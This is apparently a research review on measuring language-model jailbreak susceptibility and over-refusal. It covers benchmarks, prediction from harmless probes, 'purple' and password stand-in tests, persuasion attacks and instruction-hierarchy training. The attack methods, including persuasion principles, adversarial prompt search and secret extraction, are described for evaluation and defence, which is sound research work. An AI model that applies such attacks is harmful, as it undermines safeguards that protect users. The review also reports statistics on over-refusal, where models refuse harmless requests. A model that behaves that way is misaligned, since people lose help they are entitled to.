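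| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Single trained model | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two models trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The attack success rate fell by 86% from the first system to the last, but a tester who compared the two using only harmless requests that look harmful would conclude that training had made the model much more lenient.

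The drop in over-refusal may be narrower than the averages make it look. It came almost entirely from OR-Bench-Hard, and the harmless lookalike prompts used in training came from the same 80,000-prompt collection as that benchmark. On FORTRESS, a separate benchmark, over-refusal barely changed (6.0% to 5.4%), even though the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 6.2%.

*OPIUM* achieved a smaller improvement by adjusting its change to Qwen's internal activity so that the model would refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless lookalikes. Full answers to lookalikes rose from 56.3% to 61.3%, and compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 27.5%. However, the adjustment lost most of the safety gain from strengthening refusal alone.

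OpenAI changed what it rewards instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used in GPT-5 that scores each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response gets no credit if it is dangerous and little if it only refuses. It gets more if it gives general information without the dangerous details, or if it refuses and offers a safe alternative.

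The team trained two otherwise matched models, one with this method and one with ordinary refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's responses safe, against 87% for the second, and found the first more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, automatic grading found a small loss of safety on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The study measured helpfulness, not refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, so its evidence on over-refusal is indirect. Refusal rates may also become less informative, since a model trained this way can avoid giving harmful help without refusing.

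Developers now report that their leading models rarely comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-message requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Outsiders can't always check such claims. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), developers compete on over-refusal, but no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific tasks.

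Filters can also make a model look stricter than it is in lookalike tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers that filter for cyber misuse on Claude Fable 5.1 still block some harmless requests, and do so more readily than those on Opus 5. A lookalike test of the whole system would count these blocks as over-refusal, even if the underlying model would have answered. The tester might then wrongly expect the model to be just as strict on subjects that the filter doesn't cover.

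## Predicting attack success from answers to harmless prompts

The full text of a model's answers contains much more information than its refusal rate, which records only whether the model declined each request. Testers can use that text to find which already tested models a new one most resembles. In the main test of this idea so far, answers to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. But the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones and models often refused them, and some of the predictive power may have come from identifying each model's developer.

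Helm, Liu and Yang report this test in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They collected answers from 82 models from 24 developers and used the 79 with complete results for prediction. The models range from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From answers to a prediction

The probes came from MultiBreak, Song and colleagues' collection of scripted jailbreak conversations. Helm, Liu and Yang sent only the last message of each conversation. GPT-4o sorted these messages by subject, and the team dropped or merged the smallest groups, which left 2,622 probes in 12 groups. Eleven groups are harm categories, with 2,368 probes in total, and the twelfth contains 254 probes that GPT-4o labelled non-harmful. Leaving out the earlier messages removes part of each attack, so the measured rates may be closer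 to baseline unsafe rates than to the success rates of the full conversations.

An embedding model, a program that represents text as numbers, then turned every answer into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. To compare two models, the team measured how far apart their answers to the same probes were:

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / √m

Here μ₁ and μ₂ contain all the numbers for the two models' answers, and m is the number of probes. The double bars mean squaring every difference, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Dividing by √m keeps the distances comparable when the number of probes changes.

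In a toy case with two probes, each answer is a single number. Model U's answers are (0, 0), model V's are (0, 2) and model W's are (4, 4).

| Pair | Difference on probe 1 | Difference on probe 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and V | 0 | 2 | √(0 + 4) / √2 = 1.41 |
| V and W | 4 | 2 | √(16 + 4) / √2 = 3.16 |
| U and W | 4 | 4 | √(16 + 16) / √2 = 4 |

U and V are the most alike. If U and W were reference models with known attack success rates and V were new, a tester who used only the nearest reference model would predict the same rate for V as for U.

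The 79 models give 3,081 such distances. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, turns them into a map, much as one could reconstruct the positions of cities from a table of distances between them. The map has eight dimensions instead of two and leaves out smaller differences that don't fit.

To compare the groups of probes, Helm, Liu and Yang predicted each model's attack success rates by averaging those of the five nearest models on the map. For example, if those five have fraud rates of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60%, the predicted fraud rate is 42%. If their weapons rates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, the predicted weapons rate is 16%. The model being predicted doesn't have to answer any requests about fraud or weapons, and nobody has to judge its answers.

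The reference models still have to answer harmful prompts first. In this study, every model answered the full set of probes, for a total of about 215,000 answers.

### Harmless probes against harmful ones

The team made a separate map from each group of probes and used it to predict success rates across the categories. Every map had a lower average error than predicting the mean success rate of all the models. The map from adult content probes did best, and the map from computer intrusion probes did worst. The map from the 254 harmless probes ranked near the median of the maps from harmful categories.

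Helm, Liu and Yang conclude that the maps capture a "general behavioral posture" rather than vulnerabilities specific to each category, and that safety profiling "may not require exposing models to harmful content". The word "may" is appropriate because the paper's text gives the harmless probes' rank but not their error or a margin of uncertainty, so the size of the gap between them and the best harmful category is unclear.

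It is also unclear whether this comparison used the paper's maps made from 70 random probes or those made from whole groups. If it used whole groups, the harmless map had more probes than six of the 11 harmful ones. The difference probably didn't matter much, since adult content did best with only 90 probes available.

One category's probes can predict attack success in another, as expected if models have a general tendency to comply or refuse, but this doesn't rule out additional weaknesses in particular categories. To test for those, researchers would have to check whether a category's own probes predict its success rate better than other categories' probes do. If fraud probes clearly predicted fraud best and weapons probes predicted weapons best, the general tendency would be only part of the explanation. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

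The paper does report that subject matter affects the maps. For each pair of harmful categories, the team measured how similar the prompts were and how similar the resulting maps were. Across the 55 pairs, the two measures had a correlation of 0.649. If the maps recorded only a general tendency and random noise, similar subjects wouldn't produce more similar maps than different subjects do.

This isn't evidence of separate weaknesses either, because the method compares whole texts, and answers about financial fraud share vocabulary with answers about illegal trade. Two maps could look alike because of the words and facts in the answers, even if models were equally willing to help with every subject.

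### What the headline figure measures

The harmless probes did not produce the paper's best-known number, 0.94, which is for identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models with about 98% fewer probes than a full evaluation.

The number is the area under a precision-recall curve. A tester ranks models from most to least vulnerable and flags those at the top. Precision is the share of flagged models that are actually in the most vulnerable quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the tester flagged. The curve shows how precision changes as the tester flags more models. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking about 0.25, because a quarter of the models are in the target group.

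Helm, Liu and Yang split the 79 models at random into 50 reference models and 29 test models, and repeated this 200 times. Each test set had only about seven models from the most vulnerable quarter, but averaging over 200 splits removes much of the noise. They reached 0.94 by giving each test model 50 probes drawn at random from all 12 groups, of which on average about 45 were harmful and five harmless.

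They also combined the map with a direct count of how many of the 50 probes succeeded, and gave the count 84% of the weight. The map alone scored 0.87, and it too used mostly harmful probes.

A tester who has only harmless probes has no jailbreaks to count and must rely on the map, so the closest published figure is 0.87 rather than 0.94. The paper gives no figure for harmless probes on this task, so the real one could be lower.

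The map is most useful when a tester can use only a few harmful probes. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, a count from five probes has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which falls to 7 points with 50 probes. With five probes, the map scored 0.67 and the direct count 0.59. With 50, adding the map to the count reduced the average error by only 0.3 points.

A simpler method, a basic form of item response theory in which every prompt has the same discrimination, predicted success rates better than the map alone when given ten or more probes. The two methods seem to use different information, because combining them with the direct count gave the lowest error of any method that used probes. With five probes, the error was 10.8 points for the combination and 12.5 for item response theory alone. But item response theory needs judged answers to harmful prompts, so it can't replace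 the map in a test that uses only harmless ones.

### How harmless the probes were

All 254 harmless probes came from a collection of attacks. Song and colleagues had tried to remove requests that weren't harmful, and none of their 26 categories was for harmless requests. So either they missed these requests or GPT-4o mislabelled harmful requests as harmless. Helm, Liu and Yang report no human check of the labels. They describe the group as benign queries that share the "surface form or style" of harmful ones, which makes them lookalike prompts.

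The models evidently found many of the supposedly harmless prompts suspicious. In a later part of the study, the team sent 100 such prompts to some of the models with no defence in place. The models complied with 73% according to one judge and 68% according to another.

Models that refuse more harmless lookalikes also tend to refuse more harmful requests, and refusals resemble each other much more than they resemble full answers. A map made from answers to lookalikes could therefore place models largely by how often they refuse, which makes the central result less surprising. To test whether the rest of the text improves the predictions, one could predict success rates using only the refusal rate on the same 254 probes and compare the errors. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

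The experiment also didn't include ordinary questions, such as requests for a recipe or help with a maths problem. Almost every model answers those, so a map made from them would have to rely on differences in style, knowledge and ability. The result for lookalikes doesn't show whether such differences predict vulnerability to jailbreaks.

Another problem is that the overall success rate appears to include the harmless probes. The paper calculates it over all 2,622 probes, so an ordinary answer to a harmless question counts as a successful attack. If a model answers 90% of the harmless probes and 40% of the harmful ones, its overall rate is 44.8% instead of 40%.

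The overlap has little effect on the central result because harmless probes are only 9.7% of the total. If compliance with harmless and harmful probes varied equally between models but was unrelated, the correlation between harmless compliance and the overall rate would be only about 0.11. The overlap therefore slightly inflates the reported correlation between the harmless map and the overall rate, but it can't affect predictions for a single harmful category such as fraud.

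### Two judges with very different rates

The main judge was a keyword rule with a list of 30 refusal phrases, which gave an average success rate of 51.3%. When GPT-4o-mini classified the same answers by whether the model gave substantive help, the average was 22.6%. GPT-4o-mini therefore rejected at least 56% of the successes counted by the keyword rule.

The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 between their rates. If the rates are normally distributed, the judges would disagree about which of two models is more vulnerable in about one pair in six. The method is therefore better suited to ranking models than to estimating a rate. A prediction of 40% under the keyword rule means that a model will avoid common refusal phrases in 40% of its answers, but perhaps far fewer answers will be useful to an attacker.

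The keyword rule also makes the prediction task easier, because it measures little more than how often a model refuses, and the model's answers to lookalikes show that directly. The results under GPT-4o-mini are stronger evidence about harm, and the maps from all 12 groups correlated with the overall success rate under that judge too. But people often disagreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgments in MultiBreak.

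### Recognising the developer

A map could also make good predictions by identifying who built a model. Models from one developer share much of their training data and often their safety training, so they may have similar writing styles and similar attack success rates. If a new model writes like a Llama, its nearest neighbours will be other Llamas, and their average success rate could be a decent prediction even if nothing in the answers is related to safety.

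Language models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time on new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts came mostly from general conversations. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when another model reworded or translated the answers.

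The classifier also distinguished four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model's text can reveal something about its size as well as its developer. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 texts from each model, whereas Helm, Liu and Yang used an existing embedding model with no such training. Their map may therefore detect style less well, but it compares many answers at once.

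Refusals can be even more distinctive. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation and found that 72% were identical. Two Llama models also had their own fixed wording, but newer models varied theirs more. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for tracing a model's origin from refusal patterns in its internal activity. The method is based on the observation that these patterns stay stable in modified copies and differ between independent families.

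The developer can explain the predictions only if success rates also differ between developers. Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal and harmful compliance vary less within model families than between them. Their comparison of successive Llama and Qwen generations was too small to establish this (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), but the differences were in the expected direction.

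Predictions that depend on the developer can be accurate on average and still fail for unusually vulnerable models, where accuracy matters most. If a rushed new release writes like its developer's earlier models but is much more vulnerable, the map will place it among them and predict too low an attack success rate. The same would happen with a copy of a model altered to weaken its refusals.

Helm, Liu and Yang address this by comparing their predictions with a family baseline, the average success rate of the reference models from the same developer. Most of the 12 maps had lower errors than this baseline, and the harmless map probably did too, since it was near the median. Combining the map with the direct count also beat the baseline with five probes under both judges. So the answers seem to carry information about attack success beyond who developed the model.

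However, the baseline is easy to beat in some cases. Half of the 24 developers had only one model in the collection, and for those models the baseline uses the mean of all reference models because there are no others from the same developer to average. It also treats a developer's small, old models and its large, new ones alike. A map that reflected model size or generation could therefore beat the baseline without containing any information specific to safety.

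The random splits are a further weakness. Five developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Qwen) supplied 50 of the 82 models, so for most test models the reference set included others from the same developer. To remove this advantage, the team would have to leave all of a developer's models out of the reference set whenever it predicted one of them.

### Holding the developer constant

A second experiment avoids the problem by using a single model. Helm, Liu and Yang tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 100 different system prompts (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation). Some contained explicit safety rules, and others assigned a persona, a tone, a task or a restriction on format. With only the system prompt varying, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%.

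The developer and the underlying model were the same throughout, so they can't explain the predictions. Combining the map with the direct count identified the most vulnerable quarter with an area under the curve of 0.62 for five probes, 0.73 for ten and 0.86 for 50. The combination did better than either method alone at every number of probes, so the map added useful information.

This is the paper's best reply to the developer explanation, but it doesn't extend to harmless probes, because the team again drew probes from all 12 groups and reported no separate result for the harmless ones. The map may also have worked by grouping configurations by type of instruction. Configurations with explicit safety rules would probably resemble each other and have low attack success rates, just as models from one developer might.

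Two companion papers leave out the target model's whole family, as the jailbreak experiment should have done. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used the same kind of map to predict the scores of more than 90 models on four ability tests. The table shows the average prediction error with four questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Predicting the reference models' average | Scoring the four answers directly | Using the map |
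|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 9.3 | 19.6 | 6.8 |
| Medical exam | 13.1 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 16.7 | 10.5 |

The map had the lowest error on every test without using any relatives of the target model, so the method can work without recognising the developer. But these predictions are much easier than predicting jailbreaks from harmless probes. The four questions came from the same test as the score, and an answer to a mathematics problem shows fairly directly whether a model can do mathematics.

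Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) come closer to the harder problem in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. They used a model's answers to some tests to predict its scores on tests it had never taken, again leaving out its developer's other models. They compared this with a method that uses only scores, not answers.

In a collection of 93 models, predictions using the answers had an average error of 10.4 points, almost the same as the 10.5 points using only the scores. In a second collection of 45 mostly newer models, using the answers gave an error of 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 using only the scores. Answers to one kind of question can therefore help predict performance on another, but the benefit over using only scores varies.

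Neither paper tests jailbreaks. Only one of the 34 tasks in the second paper concerns safety, and it comes from a benchmark of how well models judge answers. Hayden Helm is the lead author of all three papers. No other team appears to have repeated the jailbreak experiment, either with new harmless probes or with all of a developer's models left out.

### Models unlike any reference model

The average of five neighbours' success rates cannot fall outside the range of those rates. Helm, Johnson and Priebe acknowledge that predictions from nearest neighbours may be inaccurate when a new model is much better than all the reference models. For the same reason, the method would underestimate attack success on a new model that was much more vulnerable than any reference model.

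The jailbreak study has an example of the first problem. When Helm, Liu and Yang grouped the 82 models by distance, 67 fell into one large group, 12 into a second and three into a third. The group of three had unusually low success rates and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.0%) and GLM-5 (2.6%). Each of these models has only two others in its group, so at least three of its five nearest neighbours must come from other groups, and its predicted rate will probably be too high.

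If the 0.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers all 2,622 probes, the model answered at most one of them, even though 254 were harmless. The team says the model mostly returned short content-filter blocks instead of explained refusals, so the rate may reflect a filter around the model more than the model's own tendency to refuse. Accessing the same model through different filtering could give a very different result.

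Predictions also depend on which reference models are available. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe repeatedly chose 20 at random instead of using the full collection, the median error on mathematics was 12.7 points, but the largest was 42.7. The jailbreak study used 50 reference models in each split, and nobody has published a similar analysis for it. To apply the method to a new kind of model, a tester would need reference models of that kind, each already fully evaluated with harmful prompts.

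### Defences that transfer between similar models

If similar models have similar weaknesses, a defence that works for one may also work for the others. Helm, Liu and Yang tested a simple defence that places one example of a refused harmful request before each new request. They prepared 220 examples, 20 from each harm category. For each of 23 models, they chose the example that most reduced the success rate of 99 attacks, then tested it on other models with 550 attacks.

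Examples borrowed from the nearest of the 23 models worked best. On 30 target models, they reduced the success rate by 32.7 percentage points under the keyword rule, compared with 28.6 points for examples borrowed from another model by the same developer. This suggests that the map captures similarities beyond a shared developer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, and the nearest model's advantage was not statistically significant on maps with four or more dimensions, including the eight-dimensional maps used for the predictions.

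A single example, the refusal of a request about economic exploitation, was the best available defence for about 40% of the target models, although the attacks covered all 11 harm categories equally. An example from one category can evidently make models more cautious about many others, as one would expect if they have a general tendency to refuse that applies across categories. The published reductions in attack success are averages over the categories, so they can't show whether the example worked equally well in each.

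The defence made the models stricter but not noticeably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With the best example for each model, compliance with the 100 harmless probes fell from 73% to 41% under the keyword rule and from 68% to 47% under GPT-4o-mini. Among 11 models with suitable data, harmful responses fell by two points more than over-refusal rose under the keyword rule, and by two points less under GPT-4o-mini.

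The team found no significant difference in this over-refusal whether the examples were borrowed from the nearest model, a model by the same developer or a model chosen at random. They recommend combining the map with defences that preserve helpful answers, but they haven't tested whether those defences also transfer best between neighbouring models.

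## Tests that declare something harmless forbidden

Predicting attack success from similar models only works if somebody has already tested those models with harmful prompts. A stand-in test avoids harmful prompts by forbidding the model to produce something harmless, such as a particular word or the answers to mathematics questions, and measuring how often attacks get the model to produce it anyway. This gives a real attack success rate, but how that rate relates to the rates for fraud or weapons is much less certain.

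### How a stand-in test works

1. The tester chooses a harmless output that a program can recognise, such as a password.
2. The tester makes the model withhold it, through either an instruction or extra training.
3. The tester asks for it plainly, to check that the model does withhold it.
4. The tester applies attacks and counts how often the forbidden output appears.

The plain requests in the third step serve the same purpose as the baseline unsafe rate in an ordinary test. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics questions. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of them, but the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 69.5%, so about 30% of the questions needed no attack.

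Exact scoring avoids the disagreements between judges that make ordinary attack success rates hard to compare. Testers can also publish every prompt and response, since none of them is dangerous.

### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined the forbidden output as simply as they could, as any text containing the word "purple". They wanted to separate failures to define unsafe output correctly from failures to enforce the definition. When a jailbreak gets a model to help with a fraud, most benchmarks don't show which kind of failure occurred. Because the definition of "purple" is unambiguous, every failure in their test is a failure of enforcement.

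The team used ChatGPT to produce 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. Without a defence, three open models with about 7 billion parameters avoided the word 11% to 15% of the time. After training on answers with and without the word, all three avoided it on all 285 test questions. Attack prompts found by an automatic search then reduced the avoidance rate to 3.5% or less.

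Kim and colleagues tried four more defences on top of this training. The table gives the share of responses without the word, as a range across the three models.

| Added defence | Attacks made before the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| More training, with attack prompts included | 100% | 0% to 9% |
| Rewording each prompt before the model reads it | 99.6% to 100% | 10% to 38% |
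| Showing the model examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 7% |
| Blocking prompts that contain unnatural text | 100% | 0% to 24% |

A tester who tried only the older attacks would have rated three of these defences as nearly perfect. Training did lengthen the search for a successful attack. For one Llama model, the search took 100 steps before any training, about 500 after the first round and 2,300 after the second. The attackers could also read the models' parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do.

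Kim and colleagues argue that methods unable to enforce a rule as simple as never saying "purple" are unlikely to enforce complicated ones. This is a fair point against those methods, but "purple" is in one respect harder to withhold than dangerous help, because a single use of the word counts as complete failure, while someone who wants to build a weapon needs a long and accurate answer.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a model can avoid a word without being able to recognise harm. When asked about red and blue, one trained model replied that they make a colour "intermediate between the two". The answer passes because it omits the word "purple", but reworded instructions for a weapon would be as dangerous as the original.

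A filter that blocks any response containing "purple" solves the problem completely, and the team showed that the same approach works on a real benchmark that measures toxic language with an automatic scoring tool. They used that tool as the filter. Toxicity fell to zero for all five models, from between 32% and 92%, with no loss on a reading test. The result does not show whether the tool recognises toxicity correctly. Another benchmark's harm classifier made a much worse filter, rejecting 64% of Llama 2's answers to ordinary reading questions.

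### Whether the answers are any good

Nikolić and colleagues used stand-ins to measure something that attack success rates usually ignore, the accuracy of the answers that an attack obtains. They made models refuse questions with known answers, then compared accuracy after an attack with the original model's accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / normal accuracy

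Accuracy after the attack covers only the questions the model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 90% right. Under attack, it answers 80 of 100 questions, and 36 of those answers are correct. The attack success rate is 80%, but accuracy has fallen by half, from 90% to 45%, so the tax is 50%.

The team used instructions or extra training to make Llama models refuse school mathematics problems, competition mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions from a set meant to approximate weapons-related knowledge. They then tried eight kinds of attack. On school mathematics, the worst attack cut accuracy by up to 92%, which took the 70-billion-parameter model from its normal 94% to about 8% of the questions it answered.

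Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored normal accuracy, so the refusal itself hadn't damaged the model's ability. How often an attack worked had no clear relation to how much it reduced accuracy, so two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

For a more realistic test, the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs and similar subjects, without changing the sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of these because of its existing safety training. Two attacks got the model to answer over 99%, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Part of that fall may be ordinary inconsistency, because the team kept only problems that the model had solved in a version about unicorns and other fanciful things, and a model can fail a problem it has solved before.

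The tax seems to be much smaller for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two other Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of scientific questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax was no smaller for larger models among three Llama models. The studies used different attacks, and Zhu and colleagues counted the best of ten ways of asking each question, which favours the attacker. They advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model much less capable.

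Zhu and colleagues didn't make the harmless questions forbidden, so the drop in accuracy on them shows how much an attack distracts a model, but not whether it gets past a safeguard. To test that, they used 25 harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's filters. Depending on the attack, anywhere from nearly none to all of the prompts got through. Many attacks failed almost every time, regardless of how much they reduced accuracy on the harmless questions.

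### Rules and secrets

Other stand-in tests give the model a rule in the conversation. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 scenarios based on children's games and computer security, such as keeping a key secret or answering only users who give the right password. A short program checks each response. Most of the more than 100 models tested broke the rules in many cases, though GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

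The chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had trained to avoid harmful outputs, followed the rules much less well than the versions without that training. When users asked directly for something a rule prohibited, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model followed the rule in 39% of cases, while Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2, did so in 70%. Yet Llama 2 was the model that refused so many harmless lookalikes in XSTest when run with Meta's original instructions, so strictness about anything that sounds harmful doesn't ensure that a model will keep a password secret.

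The rules also show that exact scoring can miss a leak. If the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", Mu and colleagues' program counts the secret as safe. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports a related problem with filters, concluding that blocking responses in which a program detects the secret text is not enough to keep it secret.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a competition in which attackers had to submit a guess at the secret. An exact guess counted as a leak, however the model had revealed the secret. This works for a short code but not for most harmful help, which has no single correct version to guess.

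Testers can also train a model to keep a secret instead of putting a password in its instructions. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to extract such secrets through prompts or from the models' internal activity. This setup is closer to a trained refusal, although the model still has only one secret to protect.

### Asking a model to insult the user

A test doesn't need to invent a rule if it uses a nearly harmless request that models already tend to refuse. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated local anaesthetic. They compared prompts using each of seven persuasion principles from social psychology with control prompts of similar length and tone. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult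 and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug.

The results for individual principles don't support the idea that the insult is an excellent stand-in, even though the average increases are almost identical (39 and 38 points).

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
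| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Social proof produced the insult 96% of the time but the drug instructions only 18%. Across the seven principles, the two compliance rates under persuasion have a correlation of about −0.3. Seven pairs are too few to establish a negative relation, but a tester who ranked the principles by their success with insults would have learned little about which ones worked for the drug request.

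The increases agree better, with a correlation of about 0.65. They are still hard to interpret, because compliance with the control prompts for the drug ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The wording of the controls evidently mattered at least as much as the persuasion, and persuasion could hardly raise compliance that was already at 99.9%.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues dropped the insult in a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on six regulated substances, and across 126,000 conversations persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. They say the increase was smaller than in their earlier study partly because the insult was an easier request. That study's results don't support this, since GPT-4o mini agreed to the insult less often than to the drug request, both with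 and without persuasion.

### Stand-ins and harmful requests on the same models

A few studies measure both kinds of resistance in the same models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how much two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before each answer. They report that on tasks with exact rules, such as solving a sum while ignoring an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

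For harmful requests, more reasoning improved resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. Human testers seeking sexual, illicit, extremist or self-harm content needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. But more reasoning made little difference against an automatic attacker that revised its prompts after each failure.

Zaremba and colleagues think this happened mostly because the judge and OpenAI's policy defined harm differently. The attacker often found a version of the request that the policy allows the model to answer, and the judge still counted the answer as harmful. If they are right, the models were following their policy. A stand-in test can't reveal this kind of mismatch, because it is designed to leave no doubt about what is forbidden.

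Training experiments provide better evidence of transfer from harmless tasks to harmful requests. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained five models on about 7,000 harmless tasks, none of which concerned safety. In half of the tasks, the user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, such as one about formatting. The team then put a short list of safety rules in the system prompt and tested the models on harmful requests. They also tested the models on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past a model's password protection.

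The table shows how far attack success fell, in percentage points, compared with the strongest alternative method.

| Model | Tensor Trust attacks | Harmful jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Attack success rose | 17.0 |

The two Qwen models that improved most in the password game also improved most on harmful prompts. The Phi model became easier to attack in the game but harder to attack with harmful prompts, so a tester using only the game would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement on harmful prompts may come from over-refusal.

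OpenAI found a similar effect in one of its models. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini to follow rules from the system prompt or the developer when a user tries to override them. Most of the rules are plainly harmless, such as avoiding a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, though a few concern swearing, sexual content and personal data. A program scored every response.

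After this training, and with a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's own safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with improvements in every category of disallowed content. This fits the idea of a general tendency that affects all kinds of harm, which the researchers strengthened using almost no harmful material. But people had defined what counted as harmful in each category of the policy, and training on harmless rules improved how well the model enforced those definitions.

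Scores on stand-in tests were a poor guide to how much training reduced unsafe behaviour. The model scored 99% on Gandalf, a password test, both before and after training, even though unsafe behaviour fell by almost nine-tenths. When people attacked the model's harmless rules, repeatedly revising their attempts, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. Neither result can be converted into a rate for harmful requests, which were measured in a different test with a different kind of pressure.

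Some of the safety gain depended on how much the model refused. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a request only looks forbidden, so refusing it counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the average safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Improvement doesn't fully carry over even between harmless rules. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that models became more resistant when conflicts between two whole tasks were added to existing rule-conflict training, so the existing training had not fixed every weakness. To justify replacing harmful prompts with a harmless stand-in, testers would need scores on both for many independently trained models. Five models from two families, or one model before and after training, can't show how well one score predicts the other.

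### New refusals and built-in ones

A model that has just learned to refuse mathematics may refuse it differently from how it refuses help with weapons. Developers teach the weapons refusal with many examples, often over several stages of training, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that this process changes the internal direction associated with refusal. Testers usually add the refusal of a harmless topic last, with a few thousand examples or a single instruction.

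The order in which a model learns refusals can affect its general ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful questions and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability, while teaching them second preserved it. A model can also learn to refuse based on superficial features of the prompt. In one model examined by *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), refusal depended on whether the prompt had a certain structure rather than on which level of instruction was in conflict.

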